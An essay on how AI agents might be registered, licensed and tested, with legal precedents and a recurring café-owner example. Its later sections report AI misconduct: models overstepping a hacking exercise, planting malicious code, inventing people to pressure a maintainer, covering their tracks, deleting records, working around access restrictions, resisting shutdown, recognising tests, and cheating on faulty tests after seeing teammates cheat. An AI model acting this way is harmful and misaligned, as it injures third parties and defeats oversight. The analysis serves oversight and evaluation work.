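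The café owner would have limited protection if the agent sent her money to the wrong place. Federal rules cap her losses from unauthorised transfers, often at $50 if she reports a lost card or password quickly. But a transfer by a person she gave access to generally counts as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. That rule makes sense for a nephew who borrows her card, but if it were applied to an AI agent's provider, it could leave her responsible for software errors she could not have prevented. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents that must operate like fiduciaries.

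### An AI law firm in England

Anyone in England and Wales may give most kinds of legal advice. The *Legal Services Act 2007* reserves only six activities for authorised people and firms, including appearing in court, conducting litigation and preparing certain property documents. A chatbot that explains to the café owner what her lease means is therefore generally outside legal regulation, even if the explanation is bad. Its provider would need authorisation to start a court case for her.

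In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield AI as a law firm, and described it as the first to offer regulated services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, the usual limit for the small claims procedure. Its software drafts a polite reminder, then a formal demand, and then the documents for a claim. When the service began, the reminder cost £2, less than any solicitor could afford to charge for writing one.

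Before authorising Garfield, the SRA looked at how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented facts and citations. To address the last of these, Garfield prevents its system from proposing case law. The software needs the client's approval before it takes a step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other law firms.

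The SRA already authorised firms as well as individuals, so it could apply its ordinary tests to the company and the solicitors behind it, and look at the software as part of how they work, without having to decide whether software has good character. The narrow field also helped, because debt claims follow a fixed procedure, most of the facts are in an invoice, and clients can usually tell whether they have been paid. Approving a system that advised on divorce would be much harder, because clients' circumstances vary more and they may mistake a poor settlement for a good one.

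Garfield's arrangements also rely heavily on human checking. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to review all of its output at first and later only a sample. This is sensible for a new system, but a small sample could easily miss an error that appears in one letter in a thousand. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard, because many clients cannot judge whether a legal document is right.

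Few American states could authorise a firm like this. They license individual lawyers, and most bar non-lawyers from owning any part of a law firm, which rules out an ordinary technology company with outside investors. Arizona dropped its ban in 2021 and in 2025 licensed Eudia Counsel, which a legal AI company set up to serve large businesses. Such firms employ lawyers who use AI to do more of the work, so Arizona did not have to license the software either.

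### Unauthorised practice in America

Outside states such as Arizona, a company whose software gives legal help has to argue that it is not practising law. The definition of practice varies by state and is usually much wider than England's six reserved activities. Applying a known rule to a particular person's problem often counts as practising law.

Courts found software companies in breach of professional licensing rules well before modern AI. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court considered a website that charged $219 to prepare bankruptcy forms. Customers answered questions, and the program decided where the answers belonged and which exemptions to claim. The website's owners argued that customers were using a tool to prepare their own forms. The court held that the business was a bankruptcy petition preparer, which the statute defines as a "person", and that it had practised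 law without a licence because the program went well beyond typing. The IRS had made much the same distinction for tax software in the 1980s.

In 1999, a federal court banned the sale of a program called Quicken Family Lawyer in Texas. The state legislature responded by exempting legal software that clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then lifted the ban. Such disclaimers have since become common, although they may not make users rely on the software any less.

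The best-known recent case concerned advertising claims rather than unauthorised practice. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and claimed that it could produce valid legal documents and check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's and had hired no lawyers to check it. An order made final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from claiming to perform like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

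The FTC relied on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies to most companies, licensed or not. This power is useful where no register covers an agent, because the company cannot escape it by arguing that software did the work. But the FTC acts after the harm, and in DoNotPay's case it acted mainly against the advertising. It would have had a harder case against a company whose chatbot gave equally bad advice but which had made no promises about it.

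Private lawsuits have had trouble filling this gap. MillerKing, a small Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay for practising law without a licence and competing unfairly. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because MillerKing could not show that it had lost a client or any income, and did not decide whether DoNotPay had practised law. Users have suffered more obvious harm, but they may not recognise bad legal work, and many have agreed to terms of service that limit their claims.

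People on the other side of a dispute may have the money and motive to sue. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. It alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a woman to try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and had drafted many baseless court filings for her. The insurer accused OpenAI of unlicensed practice, among other things, and sought compensation for the cost of responding to the filings. The woman had chosen to use ChatGPT and did not bring the lawsuit herself. A lawyer who filed those documents for her could have faced discipline, because the professional rules forbid frivolous claims even when the client wants them.

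## Who or what would be registered?

Nippon Life had an obvious company to sue, because OpenAI both trained ChatGPT and offered it to the public. If the woman had used a legal app that one company built on another's model, the insurer would have had to work out which to blame. The people designing a register have to settle this in advance, when they decide whom to list.

### Why people are easier to count

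A tax agent has one body, one legal name and one working history. If the Tax Practitioners Board bans him, no identical copy of him can take over his work. Even so, governments had to do some work before they could list people reliably. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that law created people's legal names.

Software is much harder to list. One model can run hundreds of companies' agents, its developer can change it without changing its name, and a provider can start and end copies within seconds. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets a Claude agent speed up its internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult a GPT model and a group of small Qwen models. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network.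 By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection. One could count one Claude here or 18, and the other companies' models might be separate actors or parts of the same actor.

Swarms of this kind already exist. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. Agents also change over time. A provider may replace an agent's model, then its instructions, then its memory, until nothing of the original remains. If the provider copies an agent with a bad record, it is unclear whether the record should follow the copy. Inspecting the software does not help much, because researchers still cannot read a model's goals from its code. Two instances may also behave alike while pursuing different goals.

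A register needs entries that last long enough to look up and that lead to someone who can pay or be punished, and a regulator can meet those needs without a theory of identity. The AI instance that carries out a transaction is most directly involved but owns nothing. Its developer may have plenty of money but may not know about the transaction.

### A boiler that does not fit

Suppose the café owner asks a shopping app to buy a new boiler for her espresso machine, for no more than $900. The app runs on a model that its provider rents from a developer. The app starts three copies of its agent to compare offers, and one of them asks a second agent, run by a parts-catalogue company, whether a certain boiler fits. The catalogue's agent confuses two machines with similar model numbers and replies that the boiler fits. The copy that asked buys it for $850 from a seller that accepts no returns,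 and all three copies shut down within a minute. The developer had updated the model the night before, and the new version asks users less often to confirm purchases.

All three companies contributed to the mistake, but the café owner has seen only the app. The catalogue company supplied the wrong answer, the provider let its agent spend $850 without asking, and the developer's update made the agent less likely to ask.

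### Registering a company

A register of developers would be short, and each entry could name the company, its models and the tests it had run on them. If the developer were held responsible for the boiler, it would be paying for a purchase it knew nothing about, made by a customer it had never met. It might recover the money from the other two companies under its contracts, but it would probably also forbid its customers to use the model for anything expensive. Providers could escape such a register by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can run and whose developer may be abroad. Hadfield treats registering the most capable models as a separate project from registering agents. That seems right, because a developers' register suits dangers that are present wherever a model is used, unlike the purchase of an ill-fitting boiler.

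Registering the agent provider is the most practical option for a client with a complaint. The provider's entry could record its legal name, directors and insurer, the activities its agents may carry out, and the models they use. In the café owner's case, the provider chose the spending controls and decided to rely on the catalogue, and it is the only one of the three companies she dealt with. It would refund her $850 and then pursue the other two. British financial regulation already works roughly this way when a bank rents a model.

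Providers could still evade a registration regime. A company could dissolve after a run of complaints and register again under a new name, so the entry should list its directors. It could also sell the parts of an agent for the user to assemble, which would make her its provider. Someone who runs free software on her own laptop has no provider to register.

A start-up with three employees may not be able to meet a register's conditions alone. In Britain, section 39 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets a business carry on certain regulated activities without its own authorisation if it becomes the "appointed representative" of an authorised firm. The authorised firm must accept responsibility for those activities in writing, and is then responsible for what the representative does in that business as if it had expressly permitted it. The statute calls the authorised firm the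 "principal", though it is not the client. The FCA's public register shows both the representative and the authorised firm. American brokers also register through a firm, but an appointed representative is usually a separate business.

A software provider could become an appointed representative, but the software itself could not, because the statute requires a contract between two persons. If the boiler's seller had offered credit and the app had arranged it, a bank might have been responsible for what the app's provider did in that part of the transaction.

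The extent of the bank's responsibility would depend on the terms of the appointment. In *Anderson v Sense Network* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that a firm was not responsible for a Ponzi scheme run by its representative, because the firm had never accepted responsibility for that business. In 2024 the same court held another firm, Kession Capital, responsible for a representative that had dealt with ordinary consumers. The terms of appointment prohibited this, but the court treated the restriction as a limit on how the representative did its permitted work, not on which work it could do. This problem would arise constantly with AI agents. If a bank sponsored an agent "to arrange credit of up to $900" and the agent arranged $9,000, the limit might not protect the bank.

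The British regime also shows the risk of lax supervision by sponsors. The FCA reported in 2021 that firms with appointed representatives generated 50 to 400 per cent more complaints and supervisory cases than other firms, though some of the gap must be because those firms are responsible for more people. The regulator has since tightened its rules on oversight, and in 2025 the Treasury announced that firms would need specific permission to take on representatives. A large AI platform that sponsored thousands of small providers for a fee would also be tempted to collect the money without supervising them.

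### Registering a version or a copy

An entry for a model version could record its name, its test results and what had changed since the previous version. In the boiler case, this would help an investigator see that the new version asked for confirmation less often. But a version has no money, so the register would still have to name a company to pay. Developers could avoid new entries by describing large changes as small ones, but requiring a new entry for every change would delay security fixes. The version is also only part of the agent. With different instructions from its provider, the same model might have asked the café owner before buying.

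The EU is building a register of roughly this kind. Its AI Act requires providers of the "high-risk" systems listed in an annex, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, to register themselves and the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, explain that providers must register even if they decide their listed system is not high-risk. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid registering by making that judgement privately.

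The database lists whole systems rather than each copy of them. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting a register they designed, object that the database does not control what a system does once it is running, and that most AI agents probably fall outside the annex. The café owner's shopping app would almost certainly fall outside it. Even if the app were included, the entry would list its provider, and she already knew who that was.

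Each instance could have its own entry, with a number, the user it works for, its permissions, and the agent that started it. Investigators would learn most from this option. They could find the instance that bought the boiler and see that it had relied on one answer from the catalogue's agent. Blycha and colleagues would list each sub-agent as the "child" of the agent that created it, with no more authority than its parent. They want agents registered at creation, because an agent registered later has no record of who authorised its earlier acts.

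Giving each instance a registration number achieves little if anyone can get another one. One example is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for open registers of agents, which has been live since January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that each agent receives the next number in sequence and a link to a file in which it declares its identity and abilities. Clients can then leave scores, and no gatekeeper checks any of this information.

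*AgentValve* (2026) reports measurements of these registers by Xiong and colleagues. On Ethereum and two other blockchains, more than 98 per cent of the feedback included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, because their accounts had received their first money from the same source as other reviewers' accounts. This suggests that one person controls those accounts, but does not prove collusion. Without the flagged reviewers, 16 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum would have no feedback left, compared with 78 and 87 per cent on the other two blockchains. An agent with a bad reputation in such a system can also abandon its number and take a new one, which would be much harder for a struck-off solicitor.

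### Registering a person

Another option is to name a person responsible for each agent. The entry would record her job, the agents she is responsible for and her power to change or stop them. This resembles Britain's senior managers regime. If she were the provider's head of purchasing agents, a regulator could ask her why an $850 order needed no confirmation, and penalise her if she had no good answer. The provider would still have to pay for the boiler. Providers could abuse the system by naming someone junior or, like the Queensland company with its borrowed supervisors, someone who did no supervising.

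Since January 2017, FINRA has required those primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm at a member firm to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam. Those who supervise or direct this work day to day must register too. FINRA had noticed that someone who traded shares by hand had to register, but an employee who designed a program to make the same trades might not. It was concerned that such employees might lack adequate knowledge of the securities rules.

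The rule covers only some of the people who work on the code. In a FINRA example quoted in a National Law Review article, only the employee who designs a strategy, writes the code and directs later changes would have to register. Another National Law Review article considers a firm that buys a finished algorithm from an outside company. If one employee then designs and writes a significant modification, she must register, and a registered supervisor must oversee her. The outside designer does not register, because FINRA regulates only its members and their staff.

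This is a promising precedent for agent providers, which usually buy a finished model and adapt it. The employee who gave the shopping app its tools and set its spending controls would be the obvious person to register. But FINRA wrote the rule for programs that follow instructions set in advance, so the designer can be expected to know what the program will do. Hundreds of people may have shaped the model inside the shopping app, and none of them wrote an instruction for when it should ask about boilers. A provider can also change an agent's behaviour by rewriting a paragraph of instructions, and the rule would have to specify whether that counts as a significant modification.

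A register could instead name the user, in this case the café owner, as the responsible human. That would be easy to set up, since she already has an account and a payment card. But she would have to answer for an error she couldn't have noticed, much as she does now.

### Giving the agent a company of its own

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI agent's actions to a human who can answer for them. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, as something with stable goals that a penalty could influence. They think thin identity is necessary but often will not be enough. A user may choose an agent carefully and still be unable to foresee or watch everything it does, so penalising her would prevent little harm. For a similar reason, the law holds employees responsible for their own crimes instead of punishing only their employers.

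To penalise the right agent, a court would have to know what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will not restrain Betty. If each is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly confess to what Betty did. AI agents may resemble either pair. In 2025 Palisade Research found that some models resisted shutdown, and resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Perhaps those models treated other copies as continuations of themselves, though the change in wording could have affected them in other ways.

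They avoid counting agents directly by proposing an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they were, and every act would need a secure digital certificate. Any AI agent acting with the certificate would bind the A-corp, which could not later argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority.

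The A-corp's owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. Arbel and colleagues expect the need for resources to then determine which agents each A-corp includes. Whatever its goals, an agent needs money and computing power to pursue them, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that shared control with agents whose goals differed from its own would risk losing these resources, so it would choose and monitor agents carefully. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. The survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and would try to avoid being sued because damages would leave less for those goals.

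This argument is ingenious but rests on a prediction about markets that do not yet exist. An A-corp could waste a lot of other people's money before competition removed it. The reasoning also applies best to agents that pursue long-term goals with their own budgets, whereas the copy that bought the boiler existed for less than a minute and had only the café owner's budget.

Much also depends on who owns the A-corp. If the app's provider owned it, the café owner could sue the A-corp for $850 and would recover the money if the A-corp had it. If she owned it herself, her losses would be capped at what she had put in, but the mistake over the boiler would be her own company's, and she would have to pursue the catalogue company. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, partly to encourage people to use A-corps, but would accept wider liability if experience showed a need for it. Even with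 limited liability, courts could hold the owners liable in some cases, for instance where the owners had given the A-corp too little capital.

Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) are less hostile but doubt that AI agents need legal personhood. They argue that existing law on negligence, property and companies may be enough to make someone accountable, and that a separate legal person lets humans shift their liabilities onto it.

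Argentina's government has proposed a bill on "non-human corporations". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, each one must have a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. This makes the proposal closer to registering a responsible person than its name suggests. It was still a bill in late September, when experts in a news agency report carried by ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), described it as an unprecedented leap into the void.

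A more cautious proposal in Delaware would require each test company to hold a minimum amount of capital and to tell the people it dealt with that it was a temporary experiment the state did not endorse, according to a favourable account in Fortune (2026). Officials could suspend the company or revoke its authorisation. Someone selling to the company would at least know what they were dealing with and where to complain. The programme would exclude banking and end after 30 months.

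### Bonds and number plates

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, also borrows from company law but would register agents in three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a description of the agent, which according to Blycha and colleagues covers its function, the company responsible for deploying it, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. In return, that company gets some legal protection. Full registration requires a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee set aside for claims, and a dispute-settlement contract that both people and software can read.

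Werbach hopes that the protection will persuade companies to join without a legal duty, and that the records will let insurers price the risk. The tiers would make a large difference to the café owner. With basic registration, she could find out whose agent had bought the boiler. At the standard level, she would know more about the agent but might have a weaker claim against the company. Only full registration would set money aside for her, and if the same mistake had affected ten thousand customers on one night, a single bond might not cover all their losses. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption will be enough for their own scheme. The same doubt applies here, since companies have less reason to join the more they have to hide.

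Other researchers would start with identification and leave liability to existing law. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that managing agents will require shared technical systems outside the agents. An earlier paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and others, 2024), proposed giving each instance, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information such as its safety certificates and whom to contact to shut it down. Similarly, every Boeing 747 has its own registration, but investigators who find a fault in one can warn the owners of all the others. An identifier for the instance that bought the boiler could likewise point to the model version, and so to every other user whose agent had stopped asking for confirmation.

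Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a more detailed design from a workshop of 25 researchers, regulators and company staff in August 2026. A registry outside the provider's control would connect each agent to a responsible legal person and issue an identifier that, like a number plate, did not itself reveal who that was. Someone with a good reason could ask the registry to trace it. A separate profile would list the models inside the agent, what it was allowed to do and who had given permission. The system would also have to record which agents had split from or merged with one another, and work whether an agent lasted 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

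### Checking at the moment of purchase

A client has days to look up a solicitor before hiring one, but a shop has perhaps a second to decide whether to deal with an AI agent. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, sets out three checks that software could make in that time. Its title is adapted from the "know your customer" rule that banks must follow.

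The shop first checks who sent the agent. The provider holds a secret digital key and publishes a matching public key, which a register could list beside the provider's name. The agent's request carries a signature made with the secret key, and the shop uses the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the request.

Next, the shop checks what the user allowed. The café owner would sign a separate statement that this agent may spend up to $900 on a boiler before Friday. The shop compares the order with the statement and checks that she has not cancelled her permission. It can query a list of cancelled permissions, but this fails if the list is offline. Alternatively, it can accept only permissions that expire within minutes, but this requires constantly issuing new ones. The shop needs to check the provider's registration in the same way, because otherwise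 a company that lost it in the morning could trade on its old credentials until evening.

Finally, the shop applies its own limits, such as a cap on spending or a message to the user before anything irreversible. If the order passes, the shop sends her a receipt so that she can challenge the order. Loosemore points out that a well-behaved agent would stay within its permission anyway, so the checks are for agents that somebody has hijacked.

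Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu would let each business decide how much to check about an agent's identity. A shop selling pencils might check nothing, while a bank could insist on knowing the agent's principal. This keeps small purchases quick, but it lets unregistered agents keep working wherever nobody checks. Blycha and colleagues accept that their scheme reduces harm only in proportion to the share of agents registered.

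Parts of this system exist. Payment networks have begun listing approved agents, and several governments issue digital identities that businesses can verify. But those identities belong to people and companies. Australia's *Digital ID Act 2024* covers individuals, and the EU's digital wallet can also carry proof of a company's authority or a person's qualifications. Blycha and colleagues found no national scheme in force that extends to AI agents, although a draft law in Vietnam would link software to its owner's identity.

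None of these checks would have stopped the boiler purchase. The provider's signature was genuine, and the $850 price was within the $900 the café owner had allowed for a boiler. Like a solicitor's letter of engagement, the checks establish that an agent has authority, but they don't show the shop whether it is competent.

### When the agent looks like the user

An agent can also avoid the checks by working inside the user's own browser. If the café owner logs in to a shop and lets an agent control her mouse and keyboard, the shop receives the same cookies, account name and device signals as if she were acting herself, and it has no signature to verify. Loosemore warns that software designed to detect robotic behaviour may sometimes identify a likely agent but cannot reliably determine whether she authorised it. He advises organisations to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls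 the account, not as proof that a human pressed the button.

Providers have a reason not to declare their agents, since some shops block agents they recognise. A shop that required signatures from every declared agent might therefore discourage providers from declaring them.

Loosemore proposes controlling the action, whether a person or an agent takes it. A shop can cap spending, ask the customer to confirm an unusual order, and let her undo it. She has to confirm through a separate channel, such as a fingerprint check on her phone, because an agent that controls the browser can also click "yes". Human customers would face the same interruptions, and Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu worry about the burden on people who must keep proving that they are not software.

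Undetected agents would weaken a register of providers less than a register of instances. A company that offers a browser agent to the public can owe duties to its users whether or not any shop detects the agent, and a regulator can ask for its logs afterwards. The café owner would need those logs because the seller's records would show her account, computer and card, and nothing to suggest that the agent had chosen the boiler.

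## Can an AI agent pass a fit-and-proper test?

Before registering a person, regulators assess their competence, honesty and finances. An AI agent could sit a competence exam more easily than any tax agent, overnight and as often as the examiner liked. Its honesty is much harder to examine, and it has no finances, so regulators would have to apply much of the test to the company that offers it.

### What an exam result means

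The exams that American brokers and mortgage originators take cover a small sample of a large field. This works because people who have one skill tend to have related ones. A candidate who can work out the tax on a family trust can almost certainly read a tax table, so the examiner doesn't need to test both.

Models' abilities are less predictable than people's. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested models on 51 fairly simple American tax returns and gave them all the information they needed. The best models of the time got fewer than a third right, even though models were improving quickly at competition mathematics. They used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged eligibility, whereas few people who are good at competition mathematics would have trouble finding the right table.

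Scores have risen a lot since then, but they depend heavily on how the model does the work. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on returns from the same collection. GPT-6 got 38 per cent exactly right unaided and 66 per cent when it could search the web. When it wrote a program from the official forms and instructions, the program got 95 per cent right, and 100 per cent after GPT-6 debugged it. Judging by the percentages, the unaided runs covered 50 returns and the programs 40, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is far too large for the different samples to explain.

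Claude Fable 5.1 scored 40 per cent unaided, about the same as GPT-6, but the first program it wrote got only 55 per cent right. An examiner who had seen only the unaided results would have rated the two models equal. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, beat other models at solving tax cases directly. But they did worse than the others when given the statutes and similar worked cases already translated into formal logic.

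The examiner should test the whole agent, including the tools and instructions its provider gives it. A pass for one company's filing service would be weak evidence that another service built on the same model should pass.

Whether an agent passes also depends on what the examiner counts. Unaided, GPT-6 filled in 83 per cent of individual boxes correctly but got only 38 per cent of whole returns right, because one wrong figure makes the whole return wrong. By the American mortgage exam's standard of 75 per cent, GPT-6 would pass on boxes but fail badly on whole returns, which are what the café owner cares about.

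Ordinary exams don't test for some of the ways an agent can fail. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page strongly affected whether shopping agents chose it, and that the effect varied by model. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), 77 per cent of the choices in that research came from the top half of the positions. Developers have since replaced the models involved, and newer ones may do better. But an agent with this bias could still answer every question about prices and specifications correctly, so an examiner would find the bias only by rearranging the products on the page and asking again.

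A competent professional also recognises when they are too uncertain to give advice. The logic-programs paper argues that an AI tax assistant should do the same, and should set out its steps so that taxpayers and auditors can check them. An examiner could test whether an agent recognises its uncertainty by leaving a necessary fact out of some of the returns and giving marks only to agents that ask for it. Many of the shopping agents in Visa's trial would have lost marks on this test.

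### Thirty thousand tasks without an error

A regulator might want evidence that a filing agent makes a serious error in fewer than one return in 10,000. That would be reasonable, because at that rate software that filed a million returns in a season would make 100 serious errors, while a human agent with 500 clients a year would make one in 20 years.

Call the chance of a serious error on each return p, and assume that one return has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through n returns without an error is then (1 − p)^n. The regulator wants n to be large enough that an agent with an error rate of one in 10,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

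0.9999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

An agent must complete about 30,000 returns without error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate is below one in 10,000. The number of returns needed is roughly three divided by that error rate. If the agent makes one error during the test, the number rises to about 47,000.

By the same arithmetic, after 40 correct returns out of 40, the regulator can rule out only error rates above about 7 per cent, so the best result that Han and colleagues report is compatible with one wrong return in 14. Good agents could also fail the large test. An agent with a true error rate of one in 100,000, ten times better than the regulator asked for, would still make at least one error in 30,000 returns about a quarter of the time.

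The 30,000 returns must also differ from one another and be typical of what real clients bring. An examiner who ran 50 returns 600 times each would learn little about how the agent handles other returns. The examiner also needs the correct answers. If an accountant needed an hour to prepare and check each return, the set would take her about 17 years of full-time work. A tested tax program could supply the answers much faster, but if the agent used similar software, both might contain the same mistake.

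Updating an agent may void its test result. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that shopping agents' choices shifted when a developer upgraded its model, so a seller who had adapted to one version had to adapt again to the next. A provider that updated its filing agent every month and repeated the full test after each update would need 360,000 returns a year. It could run a short set of checks after small changes and save the full test for large ones, but nobody can be sure in advance which changes are small.

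A regulator can require fewer trials where mistakes do little harm. Showing an error rate below one in 100 takes only about 300 trials without an error, which may be enough for an agent that buys things the user can send back. For filing, the regulator could admit an agent on a smaller test, restrict it to simple returns and count its real work towards the 30,000 trials if an inspector checked it.

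### When the applicant recognises the test

Professional regulators judge honesty mainly from what applicants did before they applied. A new model has no such past, and the previous version's record may be a poor guide, so the examiner has to create temptations instead. She might pose as a client and ask the filing agent to claim a van the client does not own, or give the agent a task it can finish only by breaking a rule.

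Testing an AI agent is difficult because models can often distinguish a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that researchers applied to the internal activity of six models. At the best layer of every model, the classifier scored a test prompt higher than an ordinary prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that it affects their behaviour. Earlier research summarised in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) found that leading models could identify records of tests better than chance, though not as well as people could.

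A model that does act on the information can mislead the examiner in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it may behave well because somebody is testing it, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Would-be solicitors also behave well at interviews because they are being assessed, but few would behave badly because they thought the interview wasn't real.

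A developer can look for signs that its model recognises when it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam remarks, in safety tests and in real use, that it is in a test. The two rates were about the same, except on a test in which people try to talk the model out of its safety rules. A regulator could ask every applicant for this comparison. The check is only partial because, as the report acknowledges, a model may recognise a test without remarking on it.

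### What happened in the tests of 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. An agent acted on the open internet against real people or organisations in ten of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

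In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity so that it looked harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not tell when the agent thought it was being tested.

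That uncertainty matters for a character test, because an agent that sincerely believed the maintainer was fictional did not set out to deceive a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise to investigate this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count such behaviour as evidence even when the model has written that everything is simulated. This seems right, because a solicitor who emptied a client's account would lose his practising certificate even if he said he had thought the client was an actor.

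Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in its own tests, covering seven runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup error left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, so it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that the models stuck to the tasks they had been given.

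Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of being simulated and real, and that could not be solved within its limits. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took these actions only after writing that the setting was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures mean for real use.

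Hacking exercises are very different from preparing tax returns, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary work. A smaller set of cases is closer to the daily work of a client's agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The harm was minimal, but a tax agent who lodged a form without authority because it was the quickest way to finish would breach his professional code.

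### Good alone, worse in company

All of these tests look at what an agent does alone or when it happens to be alongside others. But many agents now work in teams and read one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined whether agents that behave well alone still do so in a team, using 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading commercial models.

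Each agent received a programming problem with several automatic tests, one of which was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed only to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Working alone, 7 per cent of agents on one OpenAI model cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work, without changing the models. When the record contained a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

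Catching cheats deterred other agents less than a warning from an honest teammate did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who saw the rejected ones cheated anyway. They may have taken the idea from the record even though it showed that the cheats had been rejected. When one cheater's code was visible and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning, 12 did, and after two warnings, only two did.

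Small changes in wording also affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty record without that sentence. A provider could easily add such a sentence to an agent's instructions without considering it an update.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A character test can therefore tell models apart, which Connecticut's inquiry could not do for lawyers. But the ranking may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

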